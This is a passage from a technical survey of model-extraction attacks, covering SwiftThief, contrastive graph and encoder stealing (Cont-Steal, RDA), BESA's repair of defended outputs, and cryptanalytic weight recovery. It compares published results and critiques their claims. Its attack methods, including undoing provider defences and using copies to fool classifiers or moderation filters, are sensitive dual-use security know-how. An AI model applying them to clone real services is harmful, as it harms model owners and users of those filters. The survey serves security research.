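$$s_j = \sum_{i} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert E(x_j) - E(x_i)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The attacker queries the images with the highest scores. Each round has five such steps, and the attacker recomputes the rarest class before each one so that the round's queries don't all go to a single class. The method relies on the copy's features already grouping images roughly as the victim would.

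### Results with unrelated photographs

Lee and colleagues attacked five ResNet-18 classifiers, and the copy was also a ResNet-18. Their pool was the ImageNet training set of about 1.28 million photographs, and they computed the SimSiam loss on 50,000 random images from it that they had not sent to the victim. The attacker had none of the victims' training images, which made the setting much harder than in the CIFAR-10 attacks by Jagielski and colleagues.

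The table gives accuracy after 30,000 queries when the victim returns all its probabilities. Knockoff Nets is a plain attack. InverseNet tries to reconstruct images like the victim's training data, and MExMI looks for such images in the pool. "Contrastive pretraining" is the previous section's attack by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | MNIST digits | SVHN house numbers | GTSRB traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT satellite images | Average |
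|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 98.46% | 94.81% | 96.68% | 94.46% | 96.67% | 96.2% |
| Knockoff Nets | 74.07% | 74.56% | 74.80% | 56.12% | 64.39% | 68.8% |
| ActiveThief | 82.16% | 74.78% | 76.89% | 59.92% | 67.35% | 72.2% |
| MixMatch | 61.30% | 75.27% | 73.76% | 71.26% | 59.20% | 68.2% |
| InverseNet | 73.10% | 75.72% | 77.29% | 61.06% | 66.30% | 70.7% |
| MExMI | 81.75% | 73.21% | 67.20% | 71.83% | 68.07% | 72.4% |
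| Contrastive pretraining | 54.01% | 71.68% | 53.82% | 73.68% | 71.74% | 65.0% |
| SwiftThief | 95.51% | 88.26% | 94.20% | 79.73% | 82.78% | 88.1% |

SwiftThief beat the best rival on each task by 6 to 17 points. Contrastive pretraining was the best rival on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT but the worst on digits and traffic signs, apparently because features learned from ImageNet photographs without any input from the victim suited those tasks poorly. SwiftThief also used ImageNet photographs but did well on digits and traffic signs. This supports including the victim's answers in the contrastive training, although the two attacks also differ in other ways.

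The advantage was larger with fewer queries. With budgets of 2,000 to 8,000 queries, SwiftThief's accuracy was 2.66 times that of the next-best attack on MNIST and 1.21 to 1.67 times on the other tasks. The next-best attack on MNIST therefore had an accuracy below 38%, so it performed poorly.

Lee and colleagues claim that SwiftThief is 2.27 times as query-efficient as existing attacks, and their abstract says it needs only half as many queries. They do not show how they calculated 2.27, but it may mean that SwiftThief needed about 22,000 queries to match what the best rivals achieved with 50,000, the largest number tested. Their other results support a factor of at least 1.7. With 30,000 queries, SwiftThief reached 92% of the victims' accuracy on average, while the second-best attacks reached 88% with 50,000.

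When the victim returned only its top class, SwiftThief still did best on every task, but its average accuracy fell from 88.1% to 74.6%. On CIFAR-10 it reached 67.70%, only a point above MixMatch. With hard labels, every pair of images has a weight of 0 or 1, so the soft-supervised loss can no longer use how confident the victim was or which other classes it ranked highly.

Lee and colleagues do not report fidelity, but they used each copy to make slightly altered images meant to fool the victim. The images made with SwiftThief's copies fooled it most often at every strength of alteration, which suggests that these copies also resemble the victim more closely.

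### What each part added

To separate the parts, Lee and colleagues added them one at a time and averaged the copy's accuracy over the five tasks.

| Version | Average accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the victim's answers only | 72.22% | – |
| Adding the soft-supervised loss | 79.62% | +7.40 |
| Adding the SimSiam loss | 85.46% | +5.84 |
| Adding the extra loss for rare classes | 86.76% | +1.30 |
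| Adding the search for rare classes | 88.09% | +1.33 |

The first version's average is the same as ActiveThief's, so the comparison appears to start from that attack. The two contrastive losses account for 13.2 of the 15.9 points gained over the first version.

The largest gain came from the soft-supervised loss, which uses only queried images. It adds no information about the victim beyond what the matching loss already uses, so it must help the copy learn more from the same answers. Some of the gain may come from training on altered views, because the matching loss, as written, uses only the original images.

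Only the SimSiam loss trains on unqueried images, so it is the closest counterpart to the rotation loss. Its gain of 5.8 points is about four times what rotation added to top-1 accuracy in the ImageNet attack by Jagielski and colleagues, but the victims, image pools and budgets differ too much to show that SimSiam is the better auxiliary task. If the SimSiam loss had been added first, its measured gain might have included some of the gain the table lists for the soft-supervised loss.

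### Graph networks

Other attacks use a contrastive loss to match the victim's answers directly, without a separate task on unqueried data. *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach against networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. These networks use the features of each node and its neighbours, and inductive ones can also classify nodes that were not in their training graph.

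The attacker sends a graph to the victim and receives an answer for each node, which may be class probabilities, a feature vector, or a position on a two-dimensional map. The attacker then gives the copy an altered version of the graph, with some features hidden and some links removed or changed. This requires no further queries because only the copy processes the altered graph.

A projection head turns the victim's answer for node $i$ into a vector $v_i$ and the copy's output into a vector $c_i$. The loss for the node is

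$$\ell_i(v, c) = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(v_i, c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\text{sim}(v_i, c_k)/\tau} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{\text{sim}(c_i, c_k)/\tau}}$$

and the total loss averages this with the same expression after swapping $v$ and $c$. It has the same form as SimCLR's loss, but the victim's answer takes the place of the second view. To lower the loss, the copy has to match the victim's answer for each node and also keep the nodes apart.

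The baseline is an earlier attack by Shen and colleagues, which trained the copy to minimise the squared distance to the victim's answers. The victim's training graph had 20% of each dataset's nodes, the attacker's graph had another 30%, and the remaining 50% were used for testing. The table gives accuracy, then fidelity, when the victim returned class probabilities and both networks used the GIN architecture.

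| Dataset | Victim's accuracy | Squared distance | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 77.2% | 73.8 / 80.5 | 77.4 / 82.6 |
| Pubmed | 84.4% | 84.6 / 91.2 | 85.6 / 89.2 |
| Citeseer | 83.4% | 77.3 / 81.8 | 82.0 / 84.3 |
| Amazon | 81.9% | 86.9 / 80.8 | 91.5 / 83.9 |
| Coauthor | 91.2% | 91.3 / 93.0 | 94.2 / 95.0 |
| ACM | 89.0% | 73.3 / 75.9 | 89.5 / 91.3 |

The contrastive loss raised accuracy on all six datasets and fidelity on five. With half as many queries, the attack using this loss did at least as well as the older attack on Citeseer when the victim returned probabilities or feature vectors.

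Podhajski and colleagues say their attack gave higher accuracy in every setting, but their results include exceptions when the victim returned only each node's two map coordinates. On the Amazon dataset, for example, one type of copy reached 52.4% accuracy with the contrastive loss and 63.5% without it. Two coordinates probably contain too little information about a node for comparing it with other nodes to help.

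The accuracy figures also overstate what the attacker took from the victim. After the contrastive training, Podhajski and colleagues froze the copy and trained a classifier on its vectors with the true classes of the queried nodes. This probably explains why the copy was almost ten points more accurate than the victim on Amazon. Fidelity is the better measure here, and fidelity gains were mostly between 2 and 3 points, with a much larger one on ACM.

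### Victims that return feature vectors

Some attackers target image encoders that return feature vectors, like the speech encoders that Hsu and colleagues attacked. These attackers have no class labels to match, so the contrastive loss becomes their main objective. Unlike the rotation loss, it compares the copy's vectors with the victim's, so the attacker must query the victim at least once for every image used in the loss.

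The plain attack minimises the squared distance between the victim's and the copy's vectors for each image. *Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cont-Steal, which uses a contrastive loss instead. Cont-Steal makes two altered views of each image and sends one to the victim and the other to the copy. The loss has the same form as the one for graphs but works in only one direction. It pulls the copy's vector towards the victim's vector for the same image and pushes it away from both networks' vectors for other images.

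To measure success, Sha and colleagues trained one linear layer on the victim's features and another on the copy's, both for the same classification task. They then measured fidelity, which they call agreement, between the two classifiers. The table shows fidelity on CIFAR-10 for an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, with queries from either CIFAR-10 or another dataset, STL-10.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 queries | STL-10 queries |
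|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 78.5% | 49.9% |
| StolenEncoder | 81.1% | 76.6% |
| InfoNCE | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| Cont-Steal | 84.5% | 82.9% |

StolenEncoder, an attack by Liu and colleagues, sends each image to the victim once and trains the copy to give the victim's vector for both the original image and altered versions of it. Dziedzic and colleagues (2022) use the contrastive loss InfoNCE in their attack, which pushes apart fewer pairs than Cont-Steal does and does not alter the images. Sha and colleagues reran both attacks and note that their InfoNCE results differ from those of Dziedzic and colleagues because they tested the copy on the victim's original task.

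With STL-10 queries, Cont-Steal, which alters the images and pushes vectors apart, gained 33 points over the plain attack. StolenEncoder, which only alters the images, gained 27, and InfoNCE, which only pushes vectors apart, gained 31. Either change alone gives most of the benefit, and combining them adds a few points.

Sha and colleagues also tested removing one of the two groups of vectors that the loss pushes away, which lowered fidelity from 81.7% to 31.4% with STL-10 queries. Their text describes this group as the copy's own vectors for other images, but the table labels it as the victim's. The table's label is more plausible, because InfoNCE compares with fewer vectors than Cont-Steal and still reached 80.6%.

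The choice of query images also matters less when the victim returns feature vectors than when it returns class labels. When the attacker sent images of house numbers instead of CIFAR-10 images, the fidelity of the plain attack fell from 78.5% to 50.7% with feature vectors, but from 71.2% to 19.2% with hard labels. Cont-Steal also worked against large public encoders. With STL-10 queries, it raised fidelity from 55.0% to 90.5% for CLIP's image encoder and from 45.1% to 62.4% for MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images.

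### Storing answers to save queries

Cont-Steal needs many queries because it sends the victim a new view of every image in every training pass. Sha and colleagues estimate that an attack costs about $12, including $10 for 10,000 queries, compared with $59 to train the encoder from scratch. That estimate seems too low. In a later experiment with 2,500 images and 100 passes, Cont-Steal made 250,000 queries. At the same price, these would cost $250, more than four times as much as training the encoder.

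That experiment comes from *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which introduces an attack called RDA, designed to avoid the repeated queries. Before training, the attacker makes ten altered views of each image, sends them to the victim, and averages the ten feature vectors it returns. This average, called a prototype, is the target for that image throughout training. A single altered view may crop out the main object and get an unusual vector, and averaging reduces the effect of such views.

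RDA trains the copy with two losses. The first is a contrastive loss like Cont-Steal's, but with prototypes in place of the victim's individual vectors. The second aligns each of the copy's vectors with its prototype in both length and direction. It uses logarithms, so increasing the squared error from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.29 to the loss, while increasing it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. The loss therefore still encourages improvement in vectors that are already close to their prototypes.

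Wu and colleagues used 2,500 images from Tiny ImageNet to copy a victim encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10. They then trained classifiers for seven tasks on the victim's features and on the copy's. The table gives the copy's accuracy as a percentage of the victim's.

| Attack | Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 2,500 | 63.4% | 45.4% | 20.3% | 64.0% |
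| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 79.0% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 82.1% |
| Cont-Steal | 250,000 | 80.4% | 73.9% | 95.6% | 88.5% |
| RDA, one view per image | 2,500 | 83.8% | 77.5% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
| RDA, ten views per image | 25,000 | 85.9% | 83.1% | 101.6% | 93.7% |

RDA did slightly better than Cont-Steal with a hundredth of the queries. This result shows that an attacker can store one answer per image and reuse it throughout training. The averaging did not contribute, because RDA used only one view per image here.

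Averaging over views helps when images are scarce, but a fixed query budget is better spent on more images. With 2,500 queries, RDA's copy reached 76.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2,500 images with one view each, 71.44% from 1,250 images with two views each, and 65.38% from 500 images with five views each. With 25,000 queries, RDA reached 78.50% using ten views each of 2,500 images, while StolenEncoder reached 76.23% using 25,000 different images. Wu and colleagues did not report RDA's accuracy with 25,000 different images, which might have been higher.

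They also compared losses, keeping the ten-view prototypes. The figures are the copy's accuracy.

| Loss | Traffic signs | House numbers | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 32.79% | 62.97% | 61.00% |
| Cosine similarity | 55.53% | 75.94% | 72.54% |
| InfoNCE | 58.82% | 68.88% | 69.43% |
| RDA's contrastive loss | 65.77% | 71.15% | 72.23% |
| RDA's aligning loss | 55.96% | 76.70% | 72.55% |
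| Both RDA losses | 62.75% | 73.74% | 73.28% |

Most of the improvement over squared distance came from comparing the directions of the vectors. Cosine similarity does this without pushing any images apart, and its average was within a point of the full method's. The contrastive loss helped most with traffic signs. Wu and colleagues suggest that training with the aligning loss overfits to the query images, which hurts performance on tasks whose images look different, and that the contrastive loss reduces this overfitting.

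RDA also worked against two large public encoders, OpenAI's CLIP and one that Google pretrained on ImageNet. The copies reached between 81% and 99% of the victims' accuracy on downstream tasks. Wu and colleagues used 40,000 images for Google's encoder and 60,000 for CLIP, with ten views of each image, which made 400,000 and 600,000 queries. For CLIP, they gave the aligning loss 20 times the weight of the contrastive loss, because CLIP's feature vectors form clusters and a strong contrastive loss would spread the copy's vectors too evenly. An attacker can see such clusters in the victim's answers and adjust the loss weights without extra queries.

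### Repairing altered vectors

All of these attacks assume that the victim returns its true feature vectors. A provider can instead round them, add noise, or set the smaller values to zero. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result in which such changes reduced a copy's accuracy from 78.12% to 42.07%. With BESA, the attacker tries to undo the changes before training the copy. BESA has no contrastive loss of its own and supplements attacks like Cont-Steal and StolenEncoder.

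The attacker first trains several encoders on public images and applies a range of known defences to their outputs. This gives pairs of clean and altered vectors for each defence. The attacker uses these pairs to train, for each defence, a classifier that recognises it and a network that reconstructs the clean vector from the altered one. None of this requires queries to the victim. During the attack, the attacker uses the classifiers to detect any defence applied to the victim's vectors, then uses the matching network to reconstruct the clean vectors before computing the usual training loss.

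Ren and colleagues report that their classifiers identified the defence with more than 99% accuracy and that the repairs raised the copy's accuracy by up to 24.63%. They assume that the provider uses one of the defences the attacker prepared for, although they say the method also helped against some others.

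## Why the copy does not fully match the victim

Suppose the victim's accuracy is $a$, and the copy matches a share $c$ of its correct answers and a share $e$ of its mistakes. Then

$$\text{Fidelity} = a\,c + (1-a)\,e$$

A self-supervised loss can raise $c$ by making the copy more accurate, as in the ImageNet attack. But it does not train the copy to predict the victim's wrong class instead of the true one, so it should do little to raise $e$.

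### What the unqueried images leave out

The rotation loss does not depend on the victim, so two victims that gave the same answers to the queried images would lead to the same copy, apart from random variation, no matter how much they differed on other images.

Suppose the victim would classify a photograph of a dog as a cat, and the attacker never queried that photograph. Rotation prediction may help the copy's encoder place the photograph near other dogs. The copy's class head was trained on the victim's answers, which were mostly correct, so it will probably classify the photograph as a dog. If a copy with weaker features would have classified it as a cat, the rotation loss has raised accuracy and lowered fidelity.

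The copy will still share some of the victim's mistakes, because a dog that looks like a cat can mislead any classifier. It may share more of them if both models started from the same encoder and inherited its weaknesses. The argument also doesn't apply to SwiftThief's soft-supervised loss, which uses the victim's outputs.

### Checking the argument against published figures

A copy's fidelity minus its accuracy equals the share of images on which it repeats the victim's mistake, minus the share on which it is right and the victim is wrong. If the copy learned the victim's mistakes from the unlabelled images, this difference would rise towards the victim's error rate, which was 4.25% on CIFAR-10. When Jagielski and colleagues added MixMatch to their CIFAR-10 and SVHN attacks, accuracy rose by 3 to 35 points, but the difference changed by only −0.16 to +0.55 points. Adding rotation on ImageNet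 changed the difference just as little.

*Attackers Can Do Better*, by Oliynyk and colleagues, gives enough detail to show what a copy does when its victim is wrong. The table covers three CIFAR-10 victims. Each attack used 45,000 queries and a copy with the same architecture as the victim. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy and fidelity figures.

| Victim | Victim's error rate | Copy repeats the mistake | Copy gives the true class | Copy makes a different mistake |
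|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 8.24% | 43.6% | 39.4% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 6.39% | 21.1% | 70.7% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 2.86% | 51.4% | 39.2% | 9.4% |

Both ResNet copies started from pretrained weights, and the SimpleNet copy started from scratch. The copies repeated the most mistakes when they had started the same way as their victims, and Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that the matching start explains the repeated mistakes.

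More queries did not always help the copy learn the victim's mistakes. For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the share of correct answers that the copy matched rose from 82% with 1,000 queries to 98% with 45,000, while the share of mistakes it repeated fell from 32% to 21%. The queries were CIFAR-10 training images, which the victim had presumably learned to classify almost perfectly, so its answers contained few mistakes for the copy to learn.

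None of these attacks used a self-supervised loss, and nobody seems to have measured the same breakdown with and without one, so the evidence is consistent with the argument but does not test it directly.

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the victim's accuracy limits the copy's fidelity. This is a tendency rather than a strict limit, since fidelity exceeds the victim's accuracy whenever the copy repeats more of the victim's mistakes than it misses of the victim's correct answers. In one of their attacks, fidelity was 91.95% and the victim's accuracy was 91.76%.

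### Chance in training

Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Jagielski and colleagues measured how much this matters for an attacker who knows everything else about the victim's training. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, and trained copies on one fixed set of the victim's answers. They gave the copies the victim's starting weights, its image order, both or neither, and ran each setting ten times.

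The table gives the agreement on test images, on test images altered to fool the victim, and on images made of random pixels.

| Images | Same weights and order | Same order only | Same weights only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Altered images | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Models trained with the same starting weights and the same order of training data still disagreed on 6.3% of test images. Fixing only the weights or only the order did not reduce the disagreement. The remaining randomness came from the graphics processor, which can add numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently. These tiny differences grow over many training steps.

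The models were right on about 90% of test images. If the victim and a copy each have 90% accuracy and agree on 93.4% of images, the copy must repeat between 34% and 67% of the victim's mistakes. The models disagreed mostly on unusual images. Nearly all of 90 trained models agreed on the most typical half of the test set, by two measures of how typical an image is of its class.

On easier tasks, a copy can exceed the fidelity of about 93.4% that Jagielski and colleagues give as the limit even for an attacker with the victim's exact training set. Their own MixMatch copy reached 97.6% on house numbers. In a preliminary Fashion-MNIST experiment, fidelity rose from 95% to 96.5% when they also trained the copy to match the victim's gradients, meaning how the victim's output changes with each pixel. Ordinary queries do not return gradients, but fidelity was already above 93.4% without them.

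### Networks that are hard to learn

For some networks, theory gives a much more severe limit. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) studies networks with random weights whose units output only 1 or −1. It proves that a broad class of learning methods gets exponentially worse at imitating these networks as they get deeper.

The class consists of statistical query methods, which learn from averages over many examples and never from a single example. The learner chooses a function $\psi$ of an input $x$ and its label $f(x)$, and receives a number $v$ that is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the true average:

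$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(x, f(x))] - v\,\big| \le \tau$$

Ordinary neural network training belongs to this class, because each step follows a gradient averaged over a batch of images.

Roughly, each random layer scrambles its input further, until the labels look like coin flips to a learner that uses only averages. If each layer halved the remaining signal, ten more layers would make it about 1,000 times weaker. The number of examples needed to detect an average grows with the inverse square of its size, so the learner would need about a million times as many. In experiments, Das and colleagues found that standard deep learning could imitate shallow random networks but did much worse on deeper ones.

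*A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the original proof covers only networks with two-valued units, and proves a similar exponential bound for random networks that are wide enough.

Neither result covers trained networks. If a victim was trained by gradient descent, then gradient descent can find the function it computes, at least from the true labels, and its answers follow visual patterns. The many copies with more than 90% fidelity show that trained classifiers can be far easier to imitate than random networks. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, also point out that the result does not cover methods outside the statistical query class. One such method calculates the victim's weights from its exact outputs on carefully chosen inputs.

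### Calculating the weights

Jagielski and Papernot argue that an exact copy needs this different approach because training only makes the copy give the right predictions, not reach them the way the victim does. Jagielski and colleagues carried it out on networks with two layers of weights and, between them, ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output therefore changes in straight lines, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off.

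The attacker queries points along a line until the slope changes abruptly at a kink. Only one unit switches there, so the change in slope depends on that unit alone. Suppose the unit has weights of 2 and −3 on two pixels, and its output has a weight of 0.5 in the next layer. Across the kink, the slope along the first pixel changes by 1.0 and the slope along the second by 1.5, so the sizes of the two weights are in the ratio 2 to 3. When both pixels change together, the slope changes by 0.5, which is the difference between 1.0 and 1.5 rather than their sum, so the weights have opposite signs.

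The attacker repeats this for every pixel to recover the unit's weights up to a common factor. The size of the factor doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for it, and a few more queries determine its sign. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can find the second by solving a set of linear equations.

The attack needs logits with 64-bit precision but no natural images. On handwritten digits, copies of networks with 12,500 to 50,000 parameters agreed with the victim on every test image after 150,000 to 600,000 queries. For a network with 100,000 parameters, fidelity was 99.98% after 1.2 million queries.

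The CIFAR-10 results show the contrast with training most clearly. One victim with about 98,000 parameters classified 34.2% of test images correctly, and its copy gave the same answer on every test image, including the ones the victim got wrong. But making an exact copy takes many queries. Copying the smallest digit network took slightly more queries than the ImageNet attack with 10% of the images, even though the ImageNet victim had 193 million parameters.

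No attack of this kind can be efficient against every network. Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks that output zero everywhere except in one tiny box of the input space. If the box depends on three pixels, each with 256 brightness levels, the attacker may have to try nearly 17 million combinations to find it.

### How far direct recovery has come

Deeper networks are harder to recover because the attacker cannot directly control the inputs to later layers, and small errors in one recovered layer grow in the next. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues recovered networks with two or three hidden layers and at most about 4,000 parameters.

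*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reached eight hidden layers of eight units each, again with raw 64-bit outputs. The attack needed about 300 million queries for a digit classifier and 930 million for a CIFAR-10 classifier. It recovered more than 99% of the weights that can affect the output, but the missing weights affected the output for about a quarter of the sampled inputs. With 16 units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

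*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the victim's top class. The attack searches for places where the boundary between two classes bends, because a bend shows that a unit has switched on or off. It copied digit and clothing classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and the copies agreed with the victims on 98.5% to 100% of random noise inputs. These figures do not measure fidelity on real pictures.

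The attack took about 5 billion queries on a network with four hidden layers and 106 billion on one with six. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, that would cost roughly $8 million and $158 million. These networks have about 14,000 parameters, while the ResNet-34 victims that Oliynyk and colleagues copied by training have about 21 million.

Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can send any input. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, removed the first assumption for convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image. The positions of the zeros in the recovered weights show the size and spacing of those patches. Their method identified the architecture of every network they tested, using either raw outputs or top classes, with only a few extra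 queries.

### What the missing fidelity costs an attacker

A thief loses little. When the copy gives the true class and the victim does not, the thief has the better product.

Someone who wants to fool the victim needs a copy that reacts to altered images as the victim does, and agreement on ordinary images does not predict this well. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, agreement was about 93% on test images but only 65% to 74% on altered ones. That experiment used the victim to alter the images, whereas an attacker would use the copy. Images that Jagielski and colleagues made with directly recovered networks fooled the victim every time. Those made with the SimCLR copy that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained worked about four times in five.

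An imperfect copy is good enough for many purposes, because the attacker can test each altered image on the victim and discard the failures. If 80% of the images work, the attacker needs 1.25 attempts per success on average. Fidelity matters more if the attacker has only one attempt or if repeated failures would attract attention.

It also matters to someone looking for the victim's natural mistakes, such as banned pictures that a moderation filter lets through. The copy of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch gave the true class for 71% of the images its victim got wrong, so it would be of little use for finding those mistakes.

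## What the attacker's unlabelled data contributes

Rotation losses, contrastive pretraining and guessed labels all need a pool of images that the attacker holds but mostly never sends to the victim. The largest reductions in queries came from using pools that few attackers could obtain. For example, when Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch on CIFAR-10, the pool was the victim's entire training set without its labels.

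### Whose images the attacker holds

The attacker's pool may consist of the victim's own training images, fresh images from the same source, or unrelated public images. Many real attackers would have something in between, such as their own photographs of the objects the victim classifies. In *I Stolenly Swear*, Oliynyk and colleagues call this problem-domain data. They think it may be the most practical choice against image classifiers, though it is the least studied.

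| Attack | Attacker's pool |
|---|---|
| MixMatch on CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Victim's own training images |
| Genç's two-stage attack on CIFAR-10 | Included all the victim's training images |
| Contrastive pretraining on CIFAR-10 (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) | Own or same-source images |
| Contrastive loss on graphs | Fresh nodes from the same source |
| Rotation on ImageNet | Same kinds of object, different source |
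| MixMatch on commercial face services | Same task, presumably different source |
| SwiftThief | Unrelated ImageNet photographs |

One entry is vague because Oliynyk and colleagues use a single category, "original data", for both the victim's own training images and other images from the same source. In the rotation attack, the victim model was trained on private Instagram photographs, but the attacker's unlabelled images came from the same collection as the test images, which helped the copied model.

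A rotation or contrastive loss that doesn't use the victim's predictions should work about equally well whether the victim was trained on the attacker's unlabelled images or on similar ones. The difference can matter for the images the attacker queries, because a victim's predictions on its own training images contain few mistakes and little information about runner-up classes.

### The victim as a labelling service

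Shafran and colleagues argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that extraction depends mainly on the data the attacker already has. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier and a language model trained on the MNLI dataset to judge how two sentences relate. Their baseline attacker held a random share of the victim's training data and sent all of it to the victim. The table gives the copy's accuracy.

| Share of the training data | CIFAR-10 | MNLI |
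|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Victim | 95.54% | 83.64% |

In one experiment, the attacker started with a fraction of the CIFAR-10 training images and added other queries, such as images of house numbers or random pixels, until the total equalled the size of the training set. The extra queries improved accuracy by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of them.

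Unrelated queries can help only if the victim's behaviour on them reveals something about its behaviour on its real task. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose boundary is the line $y = \alpha x$. An attacker can find $\alpha$ from any two points on the line. But if the boundary bends several times outside the region that matters, an attacker who doesn't know where that region is may have to estimate nine parameters from at least ten points.

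In a test on real models, researchers altered the victim models to give false answers to any query below a confidence threshold, keeping those answers consistent across similar inputs. The copies' accuracy fell towards that of the baseline attacker, and sometimes below it. The effect was weaker for some text queries, which resembled the real task.

Shafran and colleagues also trained copies on the victim's probabilities, on its top class alone, and on the true labels. In all three cases, the copies learned at about the same speed and reached nearly the same accuracy. The researchers conclude that an attacker with suitable data is using the victim as a labelling service, and that other labellers may be cheaper.

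None of their attackers trained on unqueried images, but the objection applies even more strongly to attacks that do. Their baseline attacker reached 79.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries, while MixMatch reached 87.98% with 250 queries and the rest of the pool unlabelled. Anyone with that pool could label 250 photographs by hand, and Berthelot and colleagues got slightly higher accuracy from 250 true labels. An attacker therefore has less need for a victim model when the attack method makes better use of unlabelled images.

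### When the answers are worth more than labels

The victims in these experiments were trained on the same data the attacker held, so their answers could add little to the true labels. A victim trained on private data can add more, as in the billion-image experiment, where the victim's answers gave copies one to two points more top-1 accuracy than ImageNet's own labels did. Shafran and colleagues also make an exception for fields such as medicine, where labels are expensive.

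The victim's probabilities may be more useful than Shafran and colleagues found, even on familiar images. In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) attacked a CIFAR-10 victim that was 94.97% accurate, using 50,000 queries from the victim's own distribution. Knockoff Nets, a plain attack, reached 91.56%. Zhu and Hu's attack, E3, reached 94.11% when it softened the victim's probabilities with a temperature of 100. Training first on small crops and then on full images raised this to 95.48%, slightly above the victim.

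Zhu and colleagues claim to be the first to show that temperature works in extraction, although Jagielski and colleagues had already used a temperature of 1.5. The copy and the victim were both ResNet-18s, so the victim's 94.97% is what ordinary training gives with that architecture. But Zhu and colleagues do not report how E3's training routine performs with true labels, and it might do just as well. Their results therefore weaken the labelling-service argument but do not refute it.

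### Pools of unrelated images

Lee and colleagues, who developed SwiftThief, say that, in their experience, semi-supervised extraction may work less well than first reported when the attacker has no data from the victim's distribution. Their comparison of attacks using ImageNet photographs tests this. The table shows each attack's difference in accuracy from Knockoff Nets, in percentage points, after 30,000 queries.

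| Victim's task | MixMatch | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | −12.8 | −20.1 |
| SVHN house numbers | +0.7 | −2.9 |
| Traffic signs | −1.0 | −21.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | +15.1 | +17.6 |
| Satellite images | −5.2 | +7.4 |

The remark holds for most of these tasks but not for CIFAR-10, probably because ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles. On house numbers, MixMatch added 16.6 points with 250 queries when the pool was the victim's training set, but it added less than one point here. The exact sizes of the losses are uncertain because the budgets differ and Lee and colleagues had less reason to tune rival attacks than their own.

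MixMatch guesses a class for each unlabelled image, which is a problem when the images are unrelated to the victim model's task. If the victim classifies digits and an image shows a sofa, any guess is wrong. Contrastive pretraining does not guess classes, but features that separate sofas from dogs may not separate a 3 from an 8.

Unrelated images can still help if the attacker trains on them alongside the victim model's outputs. SwiftThief showed this with a self-supervised loss that produced an average gain of 5.8 points.

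*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk and colleagues) also gives some evidence from a victim that returns only its top class. It lists earlier attacks that used 30,000 unrelated images against CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attack that combined active and self-supervised learning had the highest reported accuracy, 83.06%, but two others reached 80.90% and 80.47%, so any advantage was small. None of the rotation experiments used unrelated images.

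### What better images are worth

*Attackers Can Do Better* also measures how the choice of query images affects the copy's accuracy, with everything else fixed. The victim was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with 93.61% accuracy, and returned only its top class. The copy was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The attacker queried the victim with images from CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 (a harder dataset for the same task) or Stable Diffusion (a public image generator). The table gives the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images.

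| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.31% | 71.32% | 66.06% |
| 5,000 | 89.11% | 82.19% | 69.44% |
| 10,000 | 92.01% | 84.83% | 73.72% |
| 45,000 | 95.29% | 89.43% | 77.10% |

One thousand CIFAR-10 images helped the attacker about as much as 5,000 CINIC-10 images did, and more than 45,000 generated images did. Choosing the generated images by active learning added only 2 to 5 points. Knowing the victim's architecture also mattered little. A ResNet-34 copy did 3 points worse than the ResNet-18 with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries and 1.4 points better with 45,000. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend choosing a network that suits the attacker's data, regardless of the victim's size.

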